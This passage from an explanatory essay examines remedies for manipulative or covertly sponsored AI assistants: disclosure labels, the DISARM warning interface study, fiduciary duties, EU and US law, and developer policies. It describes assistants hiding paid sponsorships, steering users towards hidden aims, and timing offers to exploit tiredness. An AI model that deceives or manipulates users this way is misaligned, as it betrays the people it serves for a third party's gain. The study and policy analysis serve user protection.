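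Supporters of the methods view should also ask why the quiet assistant is so effective. It may explain the prices well, in which case they can object only to the occasional phrase. But it could also be describing rival contracts in dull language, as the models in the bookshop experiment did with rival books, or favouring contracts that pay its owner a secret commission. DeepMind's list of eight techniques covers neither. If there were a secret commission, the quiet assistant would have misled all 1,000 of its users about whose interests it served, and supporters of the methods view would rank it as the worse of the two assistants.

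## What could protect users: labels, design, duties and law

The remedy for an assistant that earns a secret commission on phone contracts depends on what one thinks is wrong with it. People who object to hidden influence will want the company to disclose the commission. Those who worry about damaged reasoning will want a design that helps users think, and those who object to an adviser with divided interests may want to forbid the payment. Those who judge by results will consider whether customers are likely to be harmed, which is also a test in the European Union's ban on manipulative AI.

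### What a label can tell a user

A label works best when the paid material is separate from everything else. OpenAI keeps advertisements in ChatGPT apart from the answers, so users can see which words a sponsor paid for.

Suppose a phone maker pays an assistant to favour its model in a comparison. The assistant praises the sponsor's camera, mentions a rival's weak battery and leaves out a third phone that would have suited the user better. A "Sponsored" label beside the first phone would be accurate, but the user still wouldn't know that the payment also explains the remark about the battery, or that there was a third phone. If the label covered the whole answer, the user would know to discount something but not what.

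Users need to know how the advice would have differed without the sponsor's payment. A company could show them by asking an unsponsored copy of the assistant the same question and displaying both recommendations. This would require more computing, and few sponsors would welcome it, but it would disclose much more than the labels in the bookshop experiment, which left most of the steering in place.

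Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Turning down an adviser who has just admitted a conflict of interest can feel like an accusation. People may worry less about offending software, although many users of companion apps said goodbye politely even to a chatbot that was trying to stop them leaving.

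Labels are also useful regardless of how users react, because regulators and journalists can collect them, count them and compare them with what advertisers say they bought.

### An interface that points out the tactics

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, a chat window that points out manipulation during the conversation. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explains the tags that now appear under some replies. Each tag names a type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click a reply see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, the effect it may be having on them and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows how many replies used a tactic and what a healthier assistant would have done.

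The researchers first tested a prototype with 12 people. A panel beside the chat listed every tactic and hidden aim so far, but people found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

In the main experiment, 488 American adults asked for advice from an assistant with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging people towards risky decisions when they wanted help with money. About half of them used DISARM. Everyone rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Adjusted for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

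DISARM therefore did far better than the bookshop's labels, but the two experiments are hard to compare. The bookshop experiment measured people's choices, and its labels disclosed a promotion. DISARM warned people that the chatbot might be manipulating them, which is a more serious charge. People without DISARM saw no warning, so a single sentence of warning might have produced much of the benefit. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their second rating.

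The biggest obstacle to using DISARM outside an experiment is that it took its tags from the assistant's plan, which had to set out a tactic before each reply. An independent tool would have only the text of the reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, their agreement was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the team gave up on automatic detection.

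Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 replies in 1,000 are manipulative, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 manipulative replies and 95 innocent ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be wrong. The experiment did not include an honest assistant, so it did not test how such warnings would affect people's response to good advice. But after the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start.

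Warnings also depend on users to act on them. About 40% of the messages that DISARM users sent contained no pushback, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives. Users who pushed back less tended to move further towards the assistant's hidden aim, though this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative assistant. They suggest that the interface should also offer a way out of the conversation, and that the assistant should drop its hidden aim when a user objects.

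### An adviser's duty of loyalty

In some professions, the law puts the burden on the adviser instead of the client. Solicitors and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. They may not take secret payments or use what clients tell them for private gain, and they need a client's informed consent before acting with a conflict of interest. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's personal data as "information fiduciaries".

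Version A of the cinema offer would satisfy a duty of loyalty, because the assistant is carrying out the user's own request. Whether Version B would satisfy it depends on who is speaking. If the cinema's advertisement appears separately, the assistant has given no advice. If the assistant itself recommends the film, a label may not be enough, because a fiduciary must also believe the recommendation is right for the client and explain the conflict of interest well enough for the client to agree to it.

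Version C plainly breaches the duty. The company takes a secret payment and earns it by using the user's tiredness, which it learned about in conversation. A fiduciary who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over even if the client lost nothing, so it would not matter if the user loved the film. A court would not have to decide how much tiredness impairs reasoning. Version D is harder to fit under this rule because nobody paid for the timing. A duty to take reasonable care when giving advice would suit it better.

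Some evidence suggests that fiduciary duties improve human advice. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states that did and did not impose the duty on brokers. They found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But an annuity's price and returns are on record, and courts have no such figures for most of what people ask an AI assistant.

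A duty of loyalty could have considerable drawbacks. Advertising helps pay for free assistants, and a company that had to justify every recommendation might charge users or refuse to advise them. Advisers also have to know their clients, so a loyal assistant might need to ask more personal questions and keep the answers, which could add to people's worries about how much assistants already know.

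A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce. When an assistant suggests one of twenty decent films, the suggestion is not obviously disloyal, and proving that it was would require evidence of why the assistant chose that film. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that a company whose profits depend on advertising could be loyal to its users while its directors owe duties to shareholders.

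A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems by forbidding payment for recommendations an assistant makes in its own voice. Inspectors could check contracts and accounts without judging whether a recommended film suited the user's taste. The rule would still allow labelled advertisements, and it would let a shop's assistant favour the shop's own goods, as most customers expect.

### The European ban, part by part

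Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which a practice must meet to be banned. The table applies them to Version C.

| Condition | What it requires | The undisclosed ticket offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Met |
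| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because the system hides the payment and waits for tiredness |
| Distortion | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads to one they would not otherwise have made | Arguable |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Not met by one unwanted ticket |

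The Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring a human plan, so the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewarded them. Version D's learned timing would therefore fall within the second condition. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

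To meet the third condition, a regulator would have to show that the technique led people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that it substantially reduced their ability to decide. In the invented ticket experiment, 12 people in every 100 made a purchase they would not otherwise have made. This meets only the first requirement, since honest advice can change people's decisions too. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Users in Version C don't know how the system might affect them, but a company could reply that they understand what they are buying.

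The fourth condition excludes most everyday steering. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, whose significance depends on factors such as severity, duration, people's vulnerability and the number affected. The effects on individuals must still be material and significant. If a million tired users received the offer and 120,000 of them bought an extra £12 ticket, they would spend £1.44 million in total, but each would lose at most £12 and an evening.

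The same system could break the ban if it waited until someone in debt was exhausted and then offered them a ruinous loan without disclosing that the lender had paid for the recommendation. The financial harm could easily be significant. Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Tiredness is not on that list, but poverty could count as an economic situation.

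Version B is much safer for the company. The Commission does not consider personalised advertising inherently manipulative, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. An open appeal to emotion is also lawful persuasion if the information is accurate.

Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission gives these high penalties as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, but users in Version C have no reason to complain because they don't know about the payment.

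Users need to know who is paying the company behind an AI assistant, and the Act's transparency rules would not tell them. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to mark certain synthetic content, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a film already knows it is a machine. The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) in July.

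### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Ordinary consumer law fits the cinema ticket example better. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading omissions, including hiding the commercial purpose of an offer. An authority only has to show that the practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It doesn't have to show significant harm, or even that a particular customer changed their mind. Version C is therefore probably already unlawful in the EU, although the AI Act does not ban it.

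On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the existing rules and add new ones on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation. Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reviewed the text the next day. The regulation does not protect users yet, because its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

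Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU already has such a rule for online platforms, but that rule excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers. The proposal also lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026) mentions fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

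Under the proposal, continuing to use a service can also be a commercial decision. This matters for companion apps that plead with users to stay, because they may sell nothing in the conversation but still profit from the extra time. But Article 17, which covers addictive features and some interactions with AI, mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects a repeat of cookie banners, with users searching through settings that companies have little reason to make convenient.

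It is less clear whether the proposal would protect people who are merely tired. Its definition of vulnerable consumers would include those in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgement. Bereavement might qualify, but tiredness after a long day at work probably would not. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's preferred plan had included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposed article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive data, such as health information. An advertiser could therefore still time an offer for when someone is tired, unless an authority found the timing manipulative under the general rule.

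Under the related enforcement rules, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Writing for a trade association, Peters (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that the technology industry objects to the overlap with existing law. The objection is partly justified in this case, since the old directive already covers the hidden payment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal does enough about AI agents that act for consumers.

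### American rules

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a law that long predates AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC would have a strong case if the cinema's payment were hidden, because it has long considered advertisements deceptive when they pass as independent content.

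The timing would be harder to challenge if the assistant disclosed the payment. The FTC would have to show that the timing was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Unlike the European ban, this test can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. The 120,000 extra tickets would therefore help the FTC's case, though the cinema could argue that customers could have said no.

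The FTC has used its powers against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. That month the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and make money from AI companions. The orders did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

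Two states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots: New York, whose law took effect in November 2025, and California, whose law took effect in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to an AI. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during continuous use, and California requires one for users the operator knows are minors. California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. The laws address some of the most serious risks of companion chatbots, but neither prohibits a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty about logging off.

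### What developers promise

Developers have also written their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the models to steer users towards an agenda of the models' own. It counts psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. This rule does not cover a shop that instructs an assistant to favour certain goods, because the agenda is the shop's. That case falls under the document's other rules, such as those on honesty.

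Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's test. It should also take it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling people how it was influencing them. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for their customers but may not have it manipulate those customers against their interests, for instance with false urgency.

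Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm and the company should take extra precautions. In September 2025, DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A model could regularly tell users small lies, such as lies about cinema tickets, without reaching this level.

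The OpenAI and Anthropic documents deal mainly with methods, while DeepMind's framework deals mainly with potential harm. None of them guarantees how a model will behave. In the bookshop experiment, models from all three companies hid the sponsorship when instructed to in the system prompt.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because a company that advertises a rule and ignores it may be deceiving its customers.

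### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read these documents and test a model against them. Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocols and materials, which describe the methods behind the manipulation results in DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 3. An independent team with enough money to pay thousands of participants could repeat the studies with another company's model.

Testing an assistant for Version C would be cheaper. Researchers could use the paired conversations suggested for Version D, in which only the user's tiredness varies. If the assistant offered a ticket in 50% of the tired conversations and 40% of the rested ones, about 390 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to test the assistant that customers use, because a model they access directly might not have the same system prompt, memory or advertising.

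Such a test could show that tiredness changes the offer, but not whether the assistant learned the timing from users' ratings or the cinema paid for it. Outsiders normally cannot see the system prompt, the training rewards, the advertising records or the contract. An authority with the power to demand the contract and delivery records could find out who paid and whether the company chose to target tired people.
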